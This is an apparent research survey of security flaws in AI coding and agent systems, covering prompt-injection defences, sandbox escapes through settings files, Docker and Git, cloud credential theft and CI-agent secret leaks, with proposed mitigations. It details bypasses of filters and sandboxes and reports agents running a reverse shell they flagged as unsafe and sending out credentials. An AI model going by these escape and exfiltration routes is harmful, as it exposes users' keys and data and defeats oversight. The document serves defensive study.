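Unit 42 proposes five defences and matches them to the attacks. Prompt hardening means giving agents stricter instructions, which tell them to keep those instructions and their tool descriptions private, to refuse work outside a narrowly defined job, and to call tools only with the expected kind of input. Content filtering uses a separate program to check an agent's inputs and outputs, and it can block text that looks like an injection, hostile code or a secret. Unit 42 lists both measures against eight of the nine attacks.

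The other three defences are narrower, and the article lists each against two attacks. Input sanitization means that a tool checks the type, range and special characters of its input. This could make the page reader refuse internal addresses, or stop a database command from passing as a date. Vulnerability scanning looks for flaws in the tools by analysing their source code, testing them as they run, and checking the outside libraries they use. Sandboxing the code executor applies to the two credential thefts.

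Unit 42 argues that none of the five defenses is enough alone because each stops only some attacks, and only under certain conditions. In the theft of another customer's transaction, for example, the attacker supplies a valid transaction number, so a filter finds nothing suspicious and the input check passes. The attack works because the tool doesn't check who owns the record. Scanning may find this fault, but someone still has to fix it, and no sandbox setting would prevent the theft.

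For four of the attacks, the only defenses listed are prompt hardening and content filtering. In one of these, a web page makes the assistant send out the conversation. Restricting which sites the page reader may contact would be a firmer control, but a news agent could then read only approved sources.

The article is more specific about the sandbox, because it considers the default settings of most containers too loose. It recommends these:

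- **Network:** allow only the outside domains the code needs, and block metadata services and private addresses.
- **Mounts:** keep them narrow and temporary, which rules out the current directory as well as the home directory.
- **Linux capabilities:** remove CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_SYS_MODULE and CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Despite the name, these are not Hardy's capabilities. They are portions of the administrator's power, which here cover crafting raw network packets, loading code into the kernel, and a wide range of system administration.
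- **System calls:** block kexec_load, mount, unmount, iopl and bpf, which can load a new kernel, attach or detach file systems, open direct access to hardware, or load programs into the running kernel.
- **Resources:** cap processor time and memory, so that runaway code or hidden cryptocurrency mining can't exhaust the machine.

Only the network and mount settings would have stopped the two thefts. The settings for capabilities and system calls make it harder to break out of a container, which neither attack needed to do.

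### Prompt hardening and filters under pressure

The test assistant also came with a hardened set of prompts, but Unit 42 published no measurements of how much they helped. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports related measurements from an experiment in which a programming agent had to work with a service that another developer controlled. The service's error messages contained hostile instructions. One of the ten attacks tried to steal an API key, a credential for an online service. With no added defence, this attack succeeded in 86.7% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and in 53.3% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

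The experimenters then tested two additions to the prompt in a simpler research harness. One was a general warning that tool output might contain unsafe instructions. The other was a detailed policy restricting specific kinds of action, such as reading secrets or sending data out. They also gave the agents legitimate tasks that needed similar actions.

| Addition to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 | Legitimate tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini |
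|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7% | 100% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | 6.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The detailed policy worked, but it made GPT-5.4-mini close to useless for this kind of task. Reading a credential is sometimes part of the job, and a rule about the action applies regardless of who asked for it. The exception was an attack that trapped the agent in a long loop of retries. The policy stopped it every time without blocking any of the matching legitimate tasks, because such loops are easy to describe and rarely legitimate.

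Fu and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended heavily on where the hostile text appeared. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same text succeeded 8.9% of the time in a static file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message that followed the agent's own action. If this is true of other agents, a test that plants text only in documents will make them look safer than they are.

Prompt hardening is even weaker against persistent attackers. One common version marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison described, found that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time. When a search program adapted the attacks to the defence, the success rate rose above 95%.

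An attacker may not even need to adapt. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a partly simulated study, protective instructions cut the success of a single attempt from 63% to 29%, but a campaign of up to 25 attempts always succeeded. The simulation assumed that the protection wears down with repeated attempts. Without that assumption the result barely changes, because 25 independent attempts at 29% each give

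1 − 0.71²⁵ ≈ 99.98%.

Filters have similar problems. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite attacks over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard and another filter, from ProtectAI, also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Similarly, in *VeriGrey* (2026), an injection detector lowered task success from 85.0% to 50.4% when no attack was present.

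The risk also depends on the user's request. Against PIGuard, the rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. An injection in such a document can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list. The retailer's employee is therefore safer asking for a chart of monthly sales than asking the agent to deal with the supplier's notes.

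The Unit 42 article recommends Prisma AIRS, a content filter sold by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 gives no figures for the product, and Ma and colleagues did not test it. The article's advice on filtering therefore deserves more caution than its advice on mounts and network rules, which customers can follow without buying anything.

Newer models resist injection better without any added filter. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The two thefts through the interpreter would probably be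 harder to repeat today, since the attacker typed the request directly. Willison (2026) advised against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, even after a test assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts.

### Penetration tests of two products

Most of these experiments can fairly be criticized because the researchers built the systems they attacked. That criticism applies less to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), in which Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research describe tests they ran in 2025 on two proprietary products whose developers had already added safeguards.

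One product let customers of an AI service build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a web address. The testers acted as a customer with a normal account and looked for ways to reach parts of the platform that no chatbot should reach. They did not count publishing a malicious chatbot as a finding, because any customer could do that.

Two of the tools, a Python interpreter and a custom tool builder, ran code on the company's backend infrastructure. The testers asked the interpreter's model for code that would open a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone on an outside machine run commands in the container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway.

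The tool builder let customers run their own Python code from a debugging page without involving a model, so prompt hardening and safety training could not block that code.

Once inside the container, the testers found no restrictions on outgoing traffic and little filtering of system calls. The container held security certificates, environment variables with the addresses of internal services, and other system details that could help an attacker go further. Its storage also persisted between sessions, so one user might find files that another had left. The developers had imposed few limits because they saw the platform as a place for experiments and expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work, but those safeguards could not have protected the backend from the customers themselves.

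The other product was an assistant that diagnosed reported bugs in software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It started work when a project's owner tagged a report. Anyone allowed to file a report could attack the assistant by including text in it that the website did not display but the assistant read. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used them to open a reverse shell, through which they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribers' projects.

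The developers had treated the owner's tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterward, but the owner could not meaningfully consent to text that was hidden from them. The developers had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

The testers had the assistant's source code and a copy of the system in an isolated environment. They say this sped up the work and that a determined outsider could have learned similar things by using the assistant. They give no success rates, and two products are too few to show how common such faults are. They reported the findings to the people responsible but don't say whether anyone fixed the faults.

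Eykholt and colleagues recommend four groups of controls:

- **Sandboxing:** run the code under an account with few rights, let the kernel restrict its files and system calls, allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, and remove secrets and unneeded tools from the container. The traffic rule would have blocked the reverse shells in both products.
- **Access control:** decide each request by who the user is, which project the task concerns and how sensitive the data is. The bug-fixing assistant could then have opened one subscriber's project without being able to open the rest.
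- **Sanitization:** check what goes into the agent, the tool calls it requests and what comes out.
- **Logging:** record the agent's reasoning, actions and results together, so that an investigator can work out why it ran a command.

The team also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to see whether practice had improved. It had more protections than either product, including allowlists of who may send it messages and containers for running tools. But its main session ran outside any sandbox by default, with all the rights of the user's account. Planted text could in theory get the agent to edit its own settings and turn the protections off. The permission rules also applied at several levels that could override one another, so a user could weaken them by accident. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers need a hardened sandbox they can add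 with a simple call, because few developers or users have the expertise to configure one safely.

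## Reported flaws in folders shared between sandbox and host

A folder shared between a sandbox and its host creates two risks. The agent can read files its user never meant to share, as when Unit 42's test assistant searched a mounted folder for credentials. It can also leave a file that a trusted program on the host later runs. Suppose the retailer keeps a backup script in the project folder and the host runs it every night. If an agent edits the script during the day, the host runs the edited version that night with all the rights of the script's owner, even though the agent never left its sandbox.

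In 2026, researchers reported failures in one or both directions in agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

### Seven escapes through trusted programs

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven flaws that they and their colleagues at Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to produce something that a program outside the sandbox would run or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

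Several of the flaws involve Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history. One involves a hook, a command that an agent or editor runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

| Product | Route out of the sandbox | Failure mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox profile left some operating-system features within reach | Incomplete list of prohibitions | Google lowered the severity |
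| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Privileged local service | Fixed |
| Cursor | The agent changed a Python interpreter that an editor extension later ran | Settings that act as code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unusually named folder escaped the path rules, and the Git extension started a program they named | Settings that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
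| Codex | A Git command that Codex considered safe had dangerous options | Approval by command name | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a hook that Cursor ran | Settings that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The agent wrote an editor task that the host later ran | Settings that act as code | Google lowered the severity |

Antigravity's sandbox profile allowed everything it did not forbid, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Agents make gaps in a list of forbidden actions more dangerous because they can retry after a failure and combine features in ways the list's author didn't foresee.

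The Codex flaw came from judging a command by its name. The command normally just displays an earlier change to the project, so Codex let it run without asking. But Git commands have options that write files or start other programs. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy has to be based on the whole command, including its options, as well as the folder it runs in and the settings it will load.

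Docker's background service has wide access to the host, and programs on the same machine can send it requests. An agent that can reach the service can request things the sandbox forbids, such as a new container with a different folder mounted. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the service creates the container from outside the sandbox.

The other four flaws all involve project files that look like settings but cause something to run. One example is the Python interpreter in Cursor. Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with an interpreter and the libraries the project needs. The sandboxed agent is allowed to change any file in the workspace, including this interpreter, so it can replace the interpreter without breaking any rule. It might do so because it is following instructions planted in the project's documentation.

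Cursor's Python extension runs outside the sandbox and searches projects for interpreters. When it finds one, it runs it as part of the search. The agent's replacement therefore runs on the host with the programmer's rights, and can open login keys and cloud credentials that the agent could not reach. The programmer doesn't have to approve anything, because the editor treats this as a routine step.

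Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven flaws as fixed. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it judged the flaws difficult to exploit. For the sandbox profile, it noted that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted text. This is a reasonable point about likelihood, but programmers often open unfamiliar repositories, and a sandbox exists largely to limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

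Pillar sells a product that tracks which host programs read what an agent has written, so its prediction of thousands more such flaws calls for some caution. The individual findings are better supported, since the vendors fixed most of them. The overview gives no figures for how often planted text would get an agent to write the harmful file.

### Settings that the sandbox leaves writable

Three months earlier, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, another security company, had reported much the same pattern in command-line agents. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* covers Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Most of the attacks assume that hostile code or planted instructions are already active inside the sandbox. The attacker then changes the agent's own settings, and the change takes effect on the host the next time the user starts the agent.

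Claude Code's sandbox on Linux was meant to prevent this by mounting the project's settings file as read-only. However, it did so only if the file existed when the session began, which by default it doesn't. Code in the sandbox could therefore create the file and put a hook in it. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2, released 16 days after the report.

OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a later sandbox escape that affected Claude Code from version 2.1.38 until 2.1.163. It exploited the way Claude Code handled Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. An attacker could overwrite files in the user's home directory, including one that the command line loads when it starts.

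Gemini CLI's sandbox mounted the user's main Gemini folder, which holds the program's settings and the user's Google login token, and gave the container write access to it. An attacker could change the settings to run commands on the host the next time the user started Gemini, in any project. The attacker could also read the token and use it from another computer to do whatever the user's account could do in Google's cloud. Kalendarov and colleagues say the stolen login works until someone revokes it, which suggests that the file contained a refresh token as well as a short-lived access token.

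On Windows, turning on Gemini's sandbox created a further risk. Gemini looked for the software that runs containers in the project folder before the system folders. A malicious repository could include a program with the expected name, and Gemini would run it on the host before any container started.

Google acknowledged the reports in early January 2026. When Kalendarov and colleagues published on April 7, Google had not issued a fix or told them whether it accepted the findings.

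The flaw in Codex was in its file-editing tool, which could create a Codex settings folder without asking the user if the project had none. The new settings could turn off the sandbox or name a notification command, which Codex runs outside the sandbox after each turn. With a notification command, the sandbox still appears to be on.

OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings requires the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that injection was only the means of delivery and that their video shows no approval request when the folder is missing. OpenAI did not answer. The two sides partly disagree about the facts, which may help explain why OpenAI paid Pillar a bounty for a high-severity flaw in the same product.

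Asking users whether they trust a folder doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three other reports about Claude Code, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which code ran before that question appeared. In the simplest case, a developer opened someone else's repository and a hook in it ran immediately. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before loading project settings. That helps when a hostile file comes with the repository, but may not help when an agent creates one weeks after the user said yes.

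### Claude Cowork and the Mac's whole disk

Anthropic's Claude Cowork can run inside a Linux virtual machine on a user's Mac, where the user connects the folders it should work with. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder, sent a short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac without a permission request appearing. The researchers call the attack SharedRoot.

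Cowork had given the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire disk. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, could access the shared disk, and each session ran under an ordinary account. But a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for editing network packets let the session gain root access. The agent could then open anything that the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials. Because the disk was already available inside the virtual machine, the attack did not need to exploit the software that runs it.

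A kernel update would close this route, but Oren Yomtov, the lead researcher, argues that it would not solve the underlying problem, because similar kernel flaws appear regularly and any of them could give an attacker the same access. He seems to be right as long as Cowork shares the whole disk. If it shared only the connected folders, an attacker with root access inside the sandbox could not use the share to reach anything else on the Mac.

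Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running sessions in Anthropic's cloud by default, but people who run it locally are still exposed. According to *SharedRoot* (2026), a summary by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, Anthropic regarded the researchers' suggested changes as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection.

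In May, Anthropic had described Cowork's first version differently, saying that the virtual machine mounted only the user's chosen workspace and Claude's settings folder, and that nothing else on the host was visible. Both descriptions can be true if "visible" means visible to the session's ordinary user account. But Anthropic also distinguished protections that would survive an attacker with root access from those that depend on the virtual machine's kernel, and according to Accomplish, the limit on folders depended on that kernel.

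No attackers are confirmed to have used SharedRoot. Accomplish demonstrated it on its own Mac, and nobody has established whether it works on Windows. It requires hostile instructions or code to reach a local session first. Accomplish estimates that about 500,000 Mac users run such sessions.

### Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

xAI's programming agent, Grok Build, leaked files without any attacker. An independent researcher, cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the program's traffic and found that it uploaded entire repositories to xAI's cloud storage.

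In the clearest test, cereblab put a file with a unique marker in a repository and told the agent, Grok Build, to reply "OK" without reading any files. Grok Build still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository together with its history. cereblab unpacked the bundle and found the marker, along with every earlier version of the project. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

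Another test used a 12 GB repository of random files. The requests to the model totaled 192 KB, while the storage uploads had reached 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped recording. The uploads continued after the account hit its usage limit and the model stopped answering.

Secrets could also leak when the agent read a .env file, because the program sent the file's contents to the model unaltered and saved them in an archive. The test used fake keys.

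Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload. The setting concerns whether xAI may train on the data, and cereblab found no evidence either way about training. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had advertised that nothing from a user's codebase went to its servers during a session.

A sandbox around the model's commands would not have prevented the upload, because the harness itself made it. A simple allowlist of websites would not have helped either, because most of the recorded uploads went to the same server as the model requests. At first cereblab monitored only one process and concluded that the large uploads had failed, but it withdrew the claim after a fuller recording showed that they had succeeded.

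Other agents also send the files they open to a remote model, but this wholesale upload appears to have been unusual. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle in cereblab's comparison. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit interrupted the more realistic test.

xAI turned the uploads off from its servers on July 13, 2026, the day after cereblab's report, without updating the program. It also told users about a privacy command that disables retention and deletes earlier data. cereblab tested this command and found that it affects what xAI keeps, not what the program sends. Elon Musk promised that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". A later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn it on again remotely. The company had not explained why it collected whole repositories or how many users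 this affected.

In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the program in a home directory and reported that it uploaded login keys, a password database and personal photos. Cereblab's recordings confirm only that it uploaded files tracked by Git, their history, and files the agent read.

### What would have stopped these leaks, and at what cost

**Mounting only the needed folders** is the main protection against sandboxed code reading other files on the host. It would have prevented Cowork from reading the rest of the Mac. It would also have prevented code in Gemini's container from reading the Google token, if the harness could log in another way. It would have limited what Grok Build uploaded if the whole program, including the harness, had run in a container.

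In a February 2026 internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read the AWS credentials file in the home directory and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a filter looking for planted text had nothing unusual to find. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would work in such a case.

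The drawback is that users have to decide in advance what the agent needs, and the agent gets stuck when a file it needs is somewhere else. Companies can make part of that decision for them. In one version of Claude Desktop for businesses, Anthropic lets administrators list the folders that employees may attach. The software also has to handle symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to files in another. If it checks the path before following the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead to files outside that folder.

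**Read-only mounts** stop an agent in the sandbox from changing the host's files in the mounted folder. With the project mounted this way, an agent could not have replaced Cursor's interpreter or created a settings file for Claude Code. A read-only Gemini folder would have protected the settings but still exposed the token. The restriction is a small inconvenience for the retailer, because the chart can go in a separate folder, but a programming agent that can't change the project is much less useful. Cowork also offers a mode that allows writing but not deletion, which protects against lost files but does not stop an agent from adding a malicious one.

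**Temporary storage in memory** suits files that nobody needs after the session. An agent could build its own Python environment there, and an editor on the host would never find the interpreter. Anthropic's chat service similarly gives each session's code a file system that does not persist. This approach uses memory, reinstalling libraries takes time, and a crash destroys any work the agent has not saved elsewhere.

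A programming agent can edit a copy of the files freely while the original stays unchanged. The user then reviews the differences and accepts the ones that look right. TanStack, which makes open-source programming tools, provides a setup in which Grok Build edits files inside a container and reports the changes as a Git diff, a line-by-line comparison. Working on a copy would have interrupted most of the attacks through settings files, as long as no program on the host opened the copy before the review.

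Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and people may review a long list of changes just as carelessly. Reviewers should therefore look first at hooks, editor tasks and other files that can start a program. Copying back only the reviewed changes is also safer than copying the whole folder. Git is often set to ignore virtual environments, so a replaced interpreter inside one would not appear in the comparison.

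**Keeping secrets out of the workspace and its history** would have made the Grok Build upload less harmful, though the code would still have leaked. Deleting a key from the current version of a file is not enough, because Git keeps the earlier version and the uploaded Git bundle included it. A file that Git has never recorded stays out of a bundle, but the agent might still open it. Cereblab also didn't test whether Grok Build uploaded ignored files another way. The Hacker News advises users to replace any key that Grok Build could have sent, including keys they had committed and later deleted.

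Developers then need another way to supply keys to their programs, which slows setup. They can also remove old keys from a repository's history, but this disrupts everyone with an existing copy. Giving the agent a copy of the current files without the history is easier, but the agent then can't look up when or why someone changed a line, which is often useful for finding a bug.

**Blocking writes to configuration files** is less restrictive than making the whole project read-only. The block has to cover files that don't exist yet, which Claude Code and, according to Cymulate, Codex failed to do. Kalendarov and colleagues suggested that users of the older Claude Code versions create an empty settings file in advance so that the sandbox would mount it as read-only.

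Such a block can still miss files. Cursor's rules protected Git's settings by location, and Pillar got around them by using a folder with a different name. Cohen and colleagues recommend that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, so that a missed file does less damage. An extension that needs the user's full access may then stop working. The agent also can't do some legitimate jobs, such as adding a build task, unless the user approves the change.

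None of these file rules closes the route through Docker's background service. The sandbox must also block access to the service, which prevents the agent from building or testing containers for the user.

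## Reported flaws that expose an agent's tokens and keys

Narrow mounts keep files that contain keys away from sandboxed code, but many of an agent's credentials are never stored in a shared folder. The cloud platform supplies some while the code runs, and the harness holds others for its own requests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to steal both kinds. Late in 2026, one of these researchers also found a way to steal keys from a product designed to keep them out of the sandbox.

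### Credentials from the cloud platform

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its code interpreter runs each session in a new Firecracker microVM. Customers can run it in Sandbox mode, which AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external network access".

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* shows that code in this mode could still read the credentials of the interpreter's execution role. Sonrai's researchers noticed that sandboxed code could open files in S3, AWS's storage service, through the ordinary S3 programming interface, which requires credentials. They found that the code got these from the microVM's metadata service, at the same local address that AWS's other cloud machines use.

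Sonrai's first attempts to fetch the credentials failed because AWS rejected any submitted code that contained the metadata address or part of the usual path. Sonrai easily got around this filter, because it checks the text of the code before it runs, and a program can assemble the address while running. Banning more phrases wouldn't help much, since there are countless ways to write the same program. A network rule that blocks the address is a better control, because the request has to go there however the code is written. But AWS can't apply that rule to every customer, because an interpreter that uses S3 needs the credentials.

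The sandbox's network let code use the role to reach S3 but not, for instance, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. Sonrai copied the role's credentials to a computer outside the sandbox and called that service successfully, because sandbox mode restricted network access but did not narrow the role's permissions.

Sonrai's testers had permission to run code in the interpreter, so the sandbox returned the credentials to them as ordinary output. The likely attacker is therefore an employee or program that is allowed to use the interpreter but has fewer rights than the interpreter's role. Someone who can only plant text in a file needs another way to get the credentials out, such as DNS lookups, which the same sandbox allowed.

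### The missing session token and the default role

In November 2025, Unit 42 reported to AWS that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without requiring the caller to get a session token first. Requiring a token stops a web tool that has been tricked into querying the service, but not code running in an interpreter. The missing requirement therefore mattered most in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's main program and isn't meant to run users' code. There, a single fetch of the metadata address could return the agent's credentials.

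Since February 14, 2026, AWS has required the session token for all newly deployed agents. Customers can turn on this requirement for older agents, which Trend Micro recommends. For the code interpreter, AWS made the token method available but left the old method on by default, except in accounts that had never used these services. In a test described on the blog haitmg.pl, the metadata service in a new AgentCore sandbox refused a request without a token, but the address that issues tokens responded normally. Code running in the sandbox could presumably have requested a token and tried again.

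How much an attacker gains from stealing an agent's credentials depends on the agent's role. AWS offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent and automatically creates a role for it. Unit 42 found that this role gave access to AgentCore resources across the whole account, not just the new agent's own. Someone who took over one agent could download another agent's container image, find that agent's memory identifier in it, and use the identifier to read or alter the agent's conversations with users. The role also let the agent run code in every interpreter in the account, some of which might have more powerful roles.

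According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the toolkit's role can also include read access to all the account's S3 storage and full access to Secrets Manager, the AWS service where companies keep passwords and keys. Developers sometimes reuse this role for an interpreter, and an attacker who steals that interpreter's credentials could then also get the passwords and keys in Secrets Manager.

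AWS told Sonrai that reading the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the role. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". It has since added a warning to the toolkit's documentation and published a guide, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The guide warns that any code in the virtual machine can read the credentials, whatever the network mode. It advises customers to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke it have, and its example role can only read and write objects in one named storage bucket.

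AWS has a point, because only the customer knows what the agent's job requires. But AWS also wrote the toolkit's default role and originally promised complete isolation. Unit 42 argues that customers who trusted that promise often gave sandboxed interpreters permissions they would never have given one with internet access.

The metadata service also returned a signed web address that AgentCore uses to upload its logs to an internal AWS account. Unit 42 could obtain this credential, but AWS had restricted it more tightly, allowing uploads to only one location, so it was of little use to an attacker. Similarly, if the retailer's role could read only the bucket with the sales figures, a thief could get nothing else from the account.

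For predictable work, Sonrai suggests going further and having a developer write a small function that performs one operation, such as returning the monthly sales for a given region. The agent can call the function but can't access the database directly. The drawback is that a developer must write a function for each new kind of question. Sonrai also recommends organization-wide rules on who may run code in an interpreter, because at the time AWS did not support access policies attached to individual AgentCore resources.

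### Secrets held by code-review agents

Many software projects on GitHub run an agent automatically when somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. The agent runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which usually holds a token for the repository and a key for the model. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write the text the agent reads, and nobody approves its actions one by one.

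Elad Meged of Novee Security tested three agents in their vendors' own repositories: Anthropic's Claude Code Action, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged explains that prompt injection only delivered the attacks. The flaws were in the harnesses, whose decisions were each reasonable but together published a secret.

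Claude Code Action is the best example because Meged broke its security three times. At first, an outsider could file a bug report that led the agent to run a pre-approved Git command with an option that started another program. The harness ran 23 checks on such commands, mostly for suspicious characters, but this option looked ordinary and passed. In response, Anthropic removed most of the agent's command-line access.

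Meged then found a command that the harness approved automatically because it only read files. The rule that should have confined it to the workspace didn't cover it, so it could read the runner's secrets. A reporting feature then published the output of the agent's tools on a page that outsiders could see. The leak required both the access to secrets and the public output.

After Anthropic closed that outlet, Meged used the agent's tool for fetching web pages, which could visit about 98 approved sites without asking permission. One of these sites lets anyone publish files and shows each file's download count. The agent encoded the secret in its choice of files to fetch, and Meged read it from the public counts. The agent never contacted any server belonging to the attacker.

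Anthropic paid a bounty for each round of reports. In Meged's view, each patch was sound but also showed where the boundary had moved, and paying for one bypass at a time can make a design problem look solved. According to Anthropic's analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief, the exposure could include "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

Google tried to keep secrets from the agent by running its commands in a separate process with the secrets removed, but the parent process still had them, and code in the new process could read them there. Google's harness also had a list of permitted commands, but it checked the list when it set up the tools, not when it ran a command. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), Google rated the problem 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale, and changed which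 projects Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present. An attacker with the repository's credentials might have been able to alter the program that other people install.

OpenAI's workflow had two stages that shared a workspace. The first read the bug report without a GitHub token, and the second had a token to label the report. The agent in the first stage could write a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex loads as instructions when it starts, so an attacker could use the first agent to write instructions for the second. OpenAI checked the first agent's answer between the stages, but the hostile text was in the file. OpenAI has since given each stage its own copy of the repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Meged demonstrated control over the second agent's instructions, but the reports don't describe a stolen token.

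Meged proposes that the harness check again at the point where it uses something. Running a command that reads a file may be safe, for example, but the harness should decide separately whether to publish the output. Teams that use these agents can also limit what there is to steal. An agent that only labels bug reports doesn't need a token that can change the code, or a runner that holds the keys for publishing new versions. An agent that also fixes bugs needs more access, but it can write the proposed change in a stage without secrets, and a later stage can submit it after a check.

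### Service addresses that an attacker can change

An agent's harness sends its bearer token with every request to the service it uses, so anyone who can change the address of that service can get the token without tricking the harness into running a command. There are good reasons to make the address adjustable. For example, companies may want to route model requests through their own server, and developers may want to test against a local copy.

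In Claude Code, a repository's settings file could change the address to which the tool sent its API requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, found the flaw and describe it in *Caught in the Hook* (2026). They used the setting to route the tool's traffic through a monitoring program, and saw Claude Code send several requests before they had said whether they trusted the folder. Each request contained their full API key. An attacker could publish a useful-looking repository whose settings pointed to the attacker's server, and collect the key of anyone who opened it in Claude Code. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack did not involve the model.

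Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked at what a stolen key could do. Anthropic lets a team group its keys into a shared workspace, and every key in the group can use the files stored there. Uploaded files could not be downloaded, but files created by Claude's code interpreter could. Donenfeld and Vanunu therefore asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and downloaded the copy. A thief with one developer's key could get colleagues' documents the same way. The thief could also delete files, fill the 100 GB of storage, or spend the account's credit.

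The official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, rates its severity at 5.3 out of 10. That seems low for a flaw that can expose a key to a whole team's files. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user trusts the folder.

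LangSmith, a platform that developers use to monitor and debug agents, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-25750. Its Studio page took the address of the service from the link that opened it, without checking where the address led. Miggo Security, which discovered the flaw, says that a logged-in user who opened a crafted link, or visited a web page that loaded it in the background, would send a session token to the attacker. Because LangSmith stores records of what agents have done, including the inputs and outputs of their tools, the attacker could find customer records or database queries there without contacting the agents.

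The CVE Program's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw at 8.5. The stolen tokens expired after five minutes, but the attacker could steal another each time the victim opened a malicious link. LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, fixed the flaw in December 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

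LangSmith now sends the token only to addresses that the user has approved in the account settings, so a careless click no longer exposes it. Anthropic's fix changed when Claude Code sends the key, but it still seems to depend on the user's judgment, because someone who decides to trust a malicious repository also accepts its settings. Claude Code could instead ignore any service address that comes from a repository, but then teams that share such a setting would have to configure each computer separately.

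Key-bound tokens, such as those in DPoP, would also help. The wrong server would receive the token with a proof signed for its own address, and the real service would reject that proof.

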